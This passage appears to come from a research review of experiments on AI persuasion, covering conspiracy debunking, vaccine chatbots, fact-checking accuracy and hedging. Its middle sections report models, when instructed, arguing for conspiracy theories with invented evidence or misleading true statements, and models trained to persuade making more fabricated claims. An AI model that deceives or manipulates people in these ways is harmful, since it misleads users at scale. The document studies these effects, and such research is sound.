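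Effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt. But in the Kirk experiment, debunking made no measurable difference to what participants thought about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had been debunked, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up.

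Pennycook and Rand took part in all the conspiracy trials above, but a separate team has found something similar. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 American registered voters in the last days before the 2024 election. Some received AI-written counterarguments to rumors about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and others received material on unrelated election topics. Everyone then read published articles that made the claims, such as that thousands of noncitizens had voted in Nevada. The counterarguments lowered belief in the rumors both immediately and after the election.

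Linegar and colleagues also presented the counterarguments both as a conversation with a chatbot and as an ordinary article with closely matched content. The article reduced belief in the rumors about as much as the conversation did. Only a tenth of participants read articles, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but there was no sign that people need to talk to an AI to benefit from its counterarguments.

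### Chatbots and HPV vaccination

A change of 10 points on a scale does little good if people behave as before. With vaccines, researchers can check whether behavior changes. Three recent trials tested chatbots that discussed the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging trial, with 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province in China. The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 that drew on a database checked by public health experts. The other parents received whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already going on.

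By the end of the trial, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these were appointments, which the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the control group. Many parents wanted a version of the vaccine with a waiting time of six months or more, so the trial ended too early to show how many appointments led to vaccinations.

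The chatbot does not seem to have worked mainly by changing parents' minds. At the start, 74% of the chatbot group said they were willing to vaccinate their daughters, and two weeks later that share had fallen slightly in both the chatbot and control groups. The share of the chatbot group with high confidence in the vaccine rose by 5 percentage points, not significantly more than in the control group. But 49% of the chatbot group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the control group, and they scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point knowledge test that included spotting rumors. Typical users spent about three minutes with the chatbot and asked a dozen questions, most often about safety and side effects, but also about cost, eligibility and where to go.

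The expected-value model leaves out this effect because it includes only people who move from a false belief to a true one. Many of these parents already thought vaccination was a good idea and needed a reason to get around to it. If good answers help such people act, correct verdicts do more good than the model implies. Wrong verdicts might also do harm that the model leaves out, by giving parents who meant to vaccinate a reason to put it off.

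Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, found much less. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain with a child who was eligible for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. Some parents received nothing, and some spent at least three minutes with their own government's material about the vaccine. The rest talked for three minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination in either its default style or a shorter, more conversational one.

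| What parents received | Immediate rise in intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations | Intention after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | Modestly higher |
| Chatbot, default style | 0.48 | No higher |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | No higher |

All comparisons in the table are with parents who received nothing. No group had more parents who reported having vaccinated their child.

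*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a similar immediate effect in a larger experiment, with 7,368 Americans who had an unvaccinated child or no children yet. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points out of 100 and a daughter by 7.7 points. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The differences between the AI and the brochure were not statistically significant. The AI was more likely to produce changes of over 30 points, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

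### Why the vaccine trials disagree

"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on Sehgal's team, says in Scheffler's article *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. Parents in the Chinese control group got nothing new, so the gain of about 5 percentage points reflects everything that came with the chatbot, including a message every four days with a link and a reminder to use it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these messages alone may have raised interest. A good leaflet sent with the same reminders might have produced as many appointments.

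The control groups can't explain everything, however, because Sehgal's team also had a group that received nothing, and after 45 days the chatbot groups did no better than that group. Other differences probably matter too. Parents in China could return to the chatbot for two weeks, while those in the other trial had three minutes. The Chinese chatbot could also tell parents where to go and how to book. Most of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate from the start, whereas Scheffler describes the parents in Sehgal's trial as hesitant, and it is easier to get a willing parent to book an appointment than to persuade a hesitant one.

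The two trials also measured their results at different times. Hou and colleagues asked parents at the end of the two weeks, just after the reminders, and did not measure whether the effect lasted. Sehgal and colleagues also saw a clear effect at first, but it was gone in six weeks. In the conspiracy trial, the effect held for two months, perhaps because people there had spent longer on a belief they could explain and had heard answers to their own arguments.

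For the symmetry objection, whether a chatbot works better than a brochure matters less than whether it works better than giving no useful answer. Even a CDC page as persuasive as an AI doesn't help someone who never opens it. A parent who asks an AI whether the HPV vaccine is safe is already paying attention, and the AI can pass on what the brochure says. If plain information works about as well as a tailored conversation, as the trials suggest, an AI can do much of the good without trying hard to persuade anybody.

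### When users think the AI is biased

Participants in most of these trials had no particular reason to think the AI was on the other side politically. That may change as politicians accuse AI companies of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*) tested what happens when people hear such an accusation just before talking to ChatGPT.

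Researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade each person of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, with instructions not to make anything up. Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased in general.

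The remaining participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. Half of them also saw a photograph and read facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements are true, so critics on either side could make a similar case without lying.

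Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the stronger warning, which is 28% less, and by 0.93 with the milder one. The general statement about bias made no noticeable difference. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the stronger one. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more than those who saw no warning.

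Everyone in this experiment had the conversation, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the 1.20-point fall would have happened anyway. Some of it may have, for example because people answer a question a little differently the second time. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the AI's real effect. Also, not all six beliefs are purely factual. Whether the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household would, depends partly on what people want from government.

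A warning like this lowers the adoption rate, but that changes how accurate an AI needs to be only if people become more resistant to its correct verdicts than to its wrong ones, or the reverse. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only attempts to correct people, so their results can't show whether this happens. Suspicion would be useful if it made people resist wrong verdicts more than correct ones. Partisan suspicion seems unlikely to do that, since it depends on who people think is speaking, not on whether the claim is true.

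If one party's supporters come to see a popular AI as biased against them, they will benefit less from its correct verdicts and be harmed less by its wrong ones. They may also stop asking it questions. People who saw the stronger warning were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and less inclined to trust it in general.

### From volunteers to ordinary users

Everyone in the conspiracy trials began with a belief that the researchers considered false or unsupported. In the expected-value model's terms, baseline accuracy was zero and the AI's accuracy was close to 100%, so stating a verdict was almost certain to do good. The trials therefore measure how many people a correct verdict can help, but not how many a wrong one could mislead, which is a larger number.

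The trials do allow a rough estimate of the benefit. In the report's first example, 300,000 of a million users think that vaccines cause autism. If the AI changed as large a share of minds as in the first 2024 experiment, it would correct about 75,000 of them. But each person in that experiment got eight minutes of argument from an AI told to persuade them. In the trial on antisemitic theories, a bare verdict had about 30% of the effect of a full conversation. If the same ratio applied here, which is only a guess, a plain "no" would correct about 22,000 people.

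A deployed assistant falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence but not to try to persuade the user. An answer that says vaccines do not cause autism and describes the main studies includes what seems to matter most in the conspiracy trials. But it doesn't keep pressing the case, and it usually can't address the person's reasons for believing otherwise unless they mention them. The Chinese chatbot was closer to everyday use, since parents decided when to open it and what to ask, but its makers had built it for one vaccine and checked its sources by hand.

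The people who most need correcting may also be the least likely to ask for it. The trials paid their participants, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Some participants quit despite being paid. In the experiment after the Trump shooting, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with three in the unrelated chat, which had half as many participants. The main analysis counted those who quit as unchanged, so dropout doesn't explain the result, but ordinary users aren't paid to stay and may quit more often.

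On the other hand, an assistant that people use every day does not have to attract them to a debunking session. A parent who came for help with a recipe or a work email may also ask about vaccines. Studies of real use would need to measure how often people with false beliefs ask such questions and whether they listen to the answers.

None of these trials included an AI that withheld its verdict. The control groups talked about pets or firefighters, or received nothing, so the trials didn't measure what happens when somebody asks whether vaccines cause autism and hears that opinions differ. Some people might take that answer as a sign that the fear is reasonable. Others might read the CDC's page, which, based on the HPV trials, could help them as much as a chatbot would. To test the choice developers face, a trial could randomly give users either a clear verdict or a list of views, then follow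 them for several months.

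## Experiments that turn the same AI toward truth and falsehood

The trials so far measured how readily people adopt correct verdicts but not how readily they adopt wrong ones. To compare the two, researchers must have the same AI promote both kinds of verdict, which means instructing it to mislead people.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Its first version, from January 2026, covered three of the experiments and 2,724 people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the same 0-to-100 scale as in the 2024 trial. For a randomly chosen half, an AI then argued against the theory. For the rest, it argued in favor, which the researchers call *bunking*. Because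 everyone started near the middle, belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. An automated fact check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had no safeguards in the first experiment, and the second used the standard version. In both, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. In the third, it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers registered their plans in advance for all the experiments except the third.

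| Model | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about as far toward the conspiracy theory as away from it. The differences (13.6 versus 12.1 and 11.9 versus 12.9) are well within the margin of error. The standard model's safeguards hardly mattered, since it promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

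Although the average effects were equal, debunking produced more large changes in the first experiment. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7% that far and more often produced small changes. Someone who starts at 55 and drops to 10 has given up the theory, but a rise to 65 makes them only a little more suspicious. So if adopting a verdict means really changing one's mind, correct verdicts may have had an advantage.

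People did not seem to notice that the bunking AI was less truthful. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments stronger than the debunking AI's (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said they contained more new information. They also found it less adversarial. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgment while the bunking AI agreed with it. A developer who relied on users' ratings to find wrong answers would have suspected the debunking AI, even though it was more accurate.

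### Correcting people straight afterward

Because leaving people misled would have been unethical, the researchers told everyone in the bunking group that the AI might have used false information, then had them talk to a new copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before any conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below that level. In the fourth, the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, which did not undo the effect of the debunking.

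In the earlier model of lasting errors, a correction this effective would leave almost no one misled. But the correction in the experiment came within minutes, it answered the exact claims each person had heard, and people knew that the AI had misled them. A developer who discovers a mistake a year later can't easily do any of this for a million users. Late corrections may also work less well because retracted claims tend to keep influencing what people think, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*.

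### Misleading people with true statements

The instruction to be truthful cut the effect of bunking by more than half and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reason bunking weakened is that the AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

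When the AI did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could do this without lying much because carefully chosen true statements can mislead. For example, an AI could truthfully tell a parent that the first signs of autism often appear soon after a vaccination, and that autism diagnoses rose during the decades when children began to get more vaccines. If the AI leaves out that unvaccinated children develop autism at the same rate, the parent may well conclude that vaccines are to blame.

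Researchers call this *paltering*. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, defines it as using partial truths to mislead people or obscure essential facts. Leaving things out is only one method. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how AI models distort accurate facts to serve a goal, draws on earlier findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect what people conclude.

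Paltering limits how much an instruction to tell the truth can do. A fact-checker, human or automated, usually checks one claim at a time and would pass both statements about autism. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

Withholding a verdict can cause the same problem. An AI that lists facts about vaccines without stating a conclusion can still lead people to a false one, depending on which facts it lists. Such an answer may be harder to correct than a wrong verdict, because it contains no false sentence to retract.

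### Newer models and social media posts

The fourth experiment assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four newer models, which had their standard safeguards and were again allowed to invent evidence. Three of the models persuaded people in both directions.

| Model | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
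| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the bunking conversations and against it in most of the others, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that is much better at spreading true beliefs than false ones, but the other three companies had not done so.

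Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by about 9 points when bunking, which was not quite significant, and Gemini made no clear difference. When the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted people's posts about three times as much as bunking did.

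If people behave this way on real social media, correct verdicts reach more people beyond the AI's own users than wrong ones do. Premise 4 of the argument from scale assumes the opposite. But the participants didn't actually share anything, and people may be more careful when they say what they would share than when they share it.

### Steering people toward right and wrong answers

Most conspiracy theories are false, so the AI nearly always argued for the truth when debunking and for a falsehood when bunking. A quiz avoids this problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a person or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions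 and the wrong answer on the rest.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82.4% right when it steered them toward the right answer and 55.1% when it steered them toward the wrong one. Claude therefore lowered scores by 15.1 points when it misled people, slightly more than the 12.2 points it added when it helped them.

But Claude had many more people to mislead than to correct. Without it, about 30% of answers would have been wrong. Its good advice corrected 41% of those (12.2 percentage points), and its bad advice spoiled about 22% of the answers that would have been right (15.1 points). In the expected-value model, this means the adoption rate for correct verdicts was almost twice the rate for wrong ones. If misleading someone is as bad as correcting someone is good, an AI with these adoption rates does net good when it is right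 more than 55% of the time. If the rates were equal, it would have to be right more than 70% of the time. If misleading someone is three times as bad as correcting someone is good, those thresholds rise to 79% and 88%.

A follow-up used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and included questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% with good advice and 57.8% with bad advice. The same calculation gives adoption rates of 34% for correct verdicts and 23% for wrong ones, a smaller difference in the same direction.

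These figures don't prove that true claims are more persuasive in themselves. People who get a quiz question wrong may only have guessed, which makes their answers easier to change than those of people who got it right and often know why. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this more closely in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In four experiments with about a thousand people, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for true or false answers to puzzles about physics, probability and similar subjects.

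When people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth than for a false answer. Nearly all of that difference came from people who were confident and correct, who resisted false answers. People who were confident but mistaken were only slightly harder to persuade than people who were unsure.

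This advantage also depended on conversation. In one experiment, some participants saw a one-line claim about which answer was correct, with no argument. They adopted 25% of the true answers that conflicted with their own and 32% of the false ones. A short verdict from an AI is more like that claim than a five-minute debate. Most people who ask an AI a question are presumably unsure of the answer, so their own judgment may give them little protection from a wrong verdict.

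Users also don't automatically learn which AI to distrust. When participants weren't told the right answers, an AI that had been wrong on four questions in a row persuaded them on the fifth 89% of the time, and one that had been right on all four persuaded them 90% of the time. When they were told, the figures were 61% and 95%. People rarely get such feedback on disputed questions like the effect of a minimum wage.

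### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, helps explain why false arguments can work so well. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 adults in Britain on 707 political issues, such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Many of the issues were questions of value, so we can't infer much about factual disputes from the size of the effects, but the accuracy of the claims is relevant to both kinds of dispute.

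The models that gave people the most information were the most persuasive. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A plausible reason is that AI can produce a lot of information quickly.

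The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. Under most instructions, 78% of the newer version's claims were accurate, but only 62% were when it was told to concentrate on facts.

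The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect rather than the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The newer models in the conspiracy experiments fit this pattern. Gemini made the most false claims when bunking and persuaded people least, while Claude made the fewest of the three and persuaded people most. People appear to respond to how much evidence they hear, and they can't check most of it during a conversation.

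This is a reason for developers not to train an assistant to be convincing. The loss of accuracy that comes with such training could turn an AI that does net good into one that does net harm.

### An AI that is sincerely wrong

In all these experiments, the AI argued for falsehoods because researchers had told it to. The argument from scale is mainly about an AI that tries to give the right answer and gets it wrong. The researchers didn't test that case, and the results may not carry over to it.

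The safeguards helped because both models could tell that the conspiracy theories were false. GPT-5.2 refused to promote most of them, and GPT-4o promoted them less effectively when told to be truthful. An AI that mistakenly judged a theory to be true would have no reason to refuse, and it would give a million people the wrong verdict even while trying to follow an instruction to be truthful.

A sincere mistake may persuade people less than a deliberate deception, because an assistant answering an ordinary question has no instruction to win anyone over. It would normally mention some of the evidence against its verdict and say how confident it was, and it might reconsider if the user raised a good objection. It also wouldn't invent evidence on purpose.

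Other evidence suggests that an AI that believed its false answer might persuade people more. In one of their experiments, Jones and colleagues had people do the persuading instead of an AI, sometimes for an answer they had rejected. When arguing for a false answer, they succeeded 43% of the time if they had chosen it themselves and 26% if they had not. The AI models also gave up their position in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. An AI that believed its false answer would presumably give it up less often.

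A false claim that an AI accepts is also likely to have better evidence behind it than most conspiracy theories. If an AI is wrong about the minimum wage, it can probably cite real studies by respected economists. Such an error could be as convincing as the truth, and a confident, well-informed user might find it harder to resist than a false answer to a physics puzzle.

Users can't reliably tell whether an AI is misleading them on purpose or making honest mistakes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants talked to an AI that was deliberately wrong almost every time. Afterward, they thought it about equally likely that the AI had made honest mistakes and that it had been instructed to mislead them.

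Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to play the prosecutor in old London criminal trials and persuade another AI acting as a juror. With a stubborn juror, made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. When the researchers asked the models about these claims directly, the models accepted some as true, and they got worse at recognizing the claims as made up as training went on. So a model trained only to persuade may start to make sincere mistakes as well as deliberate false claims.

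### From one conversation to a million users

Costello and colleagues chose participants who were unsure, so the AI had as many people to move toward the truth as toward falsehood. Where most people already hold the true belief, an AI equally persuasive in both directions still misleads more people with a wrong verdict than it helps with a correct one.

However, each experiment had the AI steer people toward truth and falsehood about equally often, while an accurate assistant would state far more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Suppose a million people asked an AI a question and responded as the quiz takers did to Claude. A correct verdict would correct about 122,000 of them, and a wrong one would mislead about 151,000. If the AI had a 95% chance of being right, on average it would correct about 116,000 people and mislead fewer than 8,000.

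That calculation doesn't apply if somebody sets out to mislead people, because they can choose which questions the AI gets wrong and make it wrong every time. An AI's ability to persuade people equally well of truth and falsehood is most worrying in this case, especially because wide reach makes it a more attractive target. But a policy of withholding verdicts would offer little protection, because anyone who could rewrite the AI's instructions could also remove the policy.

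## Experiments with right, wrong and uncertain AI fact checks

An AI asked to check a news story sometimes makes mistakes that nobody told it to make, and sometimes answers that it can't tell. Experiments with such fact checks can show how these mistakes affect people's beliefs, and what happens when the AI gives no verdict.

### ChatGPT's fact checks in 2023

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and couldn't search the web. They asked it whether each of 40 real headlines about American politics was likely to be true. Half were true.

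The researchers then showed all 40 headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said which headlines they believed, and the others said which they would share on social media. Each half was split into four groups. One group saw only the headlines, another saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, and a third could click a button to see it. The fourth saw fact checks written by people, each of which began by stating whether the headline was true.

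ChatGPT recognized 18 of the 20 false headlines, but its answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Researchers measure this ability as *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Discernment was about 39 percentage points among people who saw only the headlines, which means they judged about 70% of them correctly. It was 4.5 points lower among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers, a difference that could be due to chance, and almost unchanged among people who could choose whether to see them. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points, or about nine more correct judgments per hundred headlines.

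| Headlines | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in the share of people who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +5 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1 point |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 points |
| False | False | 18 | +3 points |

The table compares people who saw ChatGPT's answer to every headline with people who saw none. Only the changes of −12.75 and +9.12 points were statistically significant in the main analysis. The rounded figures come from a supplementary analysis that adjusts for age and education.

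ChatGPT did more harm by wrongly calling true headlines false than it did good by correctly calling false headlines false. Part of the reason is that, without any fact check, about 36 more people per hundred believed the four true headlines it called false than believed the false headlines it called false. Its wrong answers could therefore mislead many more people than its correct answers could put right.

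That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct answers did not lower belief in false headlines. Human fact checks hardly lowered it either. Most of their benefit came from raising the share of people who believed true headlines, by 15.6 percentage points. The human fact checks confirmed all 20 true headlines, while ChatGPT confirmed only three, which may partly explain why ChatGPT fell short.

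### What "unsure" did to belief

ChatGPT began many of its unsure answers with "It is possible that" and then said it had no information on whether the event had happened. Some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support for the story. Belief in the two false headlines that got such an answer rose by 9 points, and people became more willing to share them.

Giving an unsure answer is a form of withholding, and it changed what people believed. Only people who would otherwise have rejected a headline can newly come to believe it, so the unsure answers misled a net 9% or more of that group. The earlier example of an uncertain answer assumed only 2%, so withholding may do more harm than that example suggested.

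ChatGPT also gave uncertain verdicts on 13 of the 20 true headlines. These barely changed what people believed, so they did not help people who wrongly doubted the stories. Guessing would not have been a good alternative, since prompts that forced the model to choose between "true" and "false" did not make it more accurate overall. The main problem was probably missing information, because the true headlines were more recent than the false ones and so less likely to be in its training data.

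The result for unsure answers comes from two headlines, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. DeVerna and colleagues planned the overall comparison in advance, but not the breakdown by type of answer. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI endorses a false story.

The sample has problems too. The researchers recruited the people who saw human fact checks about a year after the others, so the 18-point gain may partly reflect differences between the groups. They also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, which was half to two-thirds of the people in the groups with data. To pass, people had to remember to answer "yes" to a headline claiming that the sky is yellow, so anyone who clicked "yes" to everything would have passed.

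When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, as people can in ordinary life, about half looked at nearly all of them and the rest at only a few. For false headlines that ChatGPT called false, belief was 29 points higher when people had chosen to see its answer than when they hadn't. This suggests that offering correct answers is not enough to make people accept them. It doesn't show that the answers misled people, because those who already believed a story may have been more curious about it.

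### Chatbots that search the web

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 705 Americans and a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, then discussed each one with the chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot began its answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and usually cited at least three sources.

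| Chatbot's verdict | Trust in true headlines, experiment 1 | Trust in true headlines, experiment 2 | Trust in false headlines, experiment 1 | Trust in false headlines, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Here correct verdicts clearly helped, and wrong ones did harm. A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. "False" verdicts lowered trust in true headlines slightly more than in false ones, probably because people trusted the true ones more to begin with and so had more trust to lose.

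The gains outweighed the losses because the chatbot was usually right. It correctly labeled at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones. Even if it had been plainly wrong about all the others, the changes in the first experiment imply that average trust would have risen by 0.55 points for true headlines and fallen by 0.60 points for false ones.

Nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to the chatbot, so people may have changed some ratings just because they thought again. The researchers also did not randomize which headlines the chatbot got wrong. It presumably made more mistakes where the evidence was confusing, and people may be easier to mislead about those stories.

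A verdict of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers in 2023 had raised belief in them. The wording may explain the difference. An AI that searches the web and reports "Unverifiable" seems to have looked for support and found none, while "It is possible that" makes a story sound plausible. The "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other.

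If people do interpret "unverifiable" as a weak "false", the effect of withholding a verdict depends on how they phrase the question. The answer "unverifiable" might make a parent less worried if they asked whether vaccines cause autism, but more worried if they asked whether vaccines are safe, although the AI has the same information in both cases.

He and colleagues also gave the chatbot a political slant. One version searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and another searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both had instructions to reflect the matching ideology, but also to include fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Most people noticed the slant, but it hardly changed how much the verdicts influenced them. The main exception was in the first experiment, where correct verdicts raised trust less when both the true headline and the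 chatbot seemed politically distant from the user.

This is more encouraging than DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. Noticing a slant may matter less than being warned about it just before the conversation. But when participants in the second experiment could choose which version to use, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If real users split this way, each party's supporters would tend to share their chatbot's mistakes.

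### How sure the AI sounds

An AI can also give a verdict but sound unsure of it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's answer. Some answers gave one fact and one source, and others gave several facts, sources and statistics. The researchers also varied the tone. Some answers were hedged, such as one that said the location of the 2016 Summer Olympics "might be Rio de Janeiro". Others stated the answer plainly or added phrases such as "undoubtedly".

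The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. The share of claims they judged correctly rose from 63% to 80%, so on balance the AI corrected almost half of their mistakes, well above the 20% adoption rate in the earlier examples. But people had little reason to care about most of these claims, and the researchers had excluded ten participants who scored below 50% on this task.

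Detailed answers were more persuasive than brief ones. Across facts and opinions, plain answers moved people an average of 15.6 points toward the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2 points and hedged ones 10.6 points, about a third less than plain ones. People moved away from the AI's position in 23% of cases when it hedged, compared with about 18% when it didn't.

Misunderstanding caused many of these moves in the wrong direction. People misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases. When they did, they moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. Hedging did not make such misreadings noticeably more common, so it probably put people off in some other way, perhaps by making the AI seem unreliable.

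Hedging could still be worthwhile if it mostly weakened the influence of wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a small test in which people worked with an AI on a shared task. When the AI hedged only messages that the researchers knew were wrong, people accepted its correct messages almost as often as before (74% of the time, compared with 79%). When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedged messages were correct. Acceptance then fell by 18 points for correct messages in general and by 16 points for the errors it had hedged. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they illustrate the risk that an AI that doesn't know when it is wrong may lose as much by hedging as it gains.

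Evidence seems to protect people better. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, along with the AI's level of certainty. With one click, people could open two documents containing the underlying evidence. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research.

Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time. Higher stated certainty made them more willing to use a verdict (63% against 47%), but whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or neither made no difference. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim.

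Deciding to use a verdict is not quite the same as believing it, but if people also believe correct verdicts twice as often as wrong ones, an AI can be somewhat less accurate and still do net good. Correct verdicts may have a smaller advantage in everyday use, where the evidence is usually behind a link to another site. Warren and colleagues note that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed such links.

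### Weighing wrong answers against right ones

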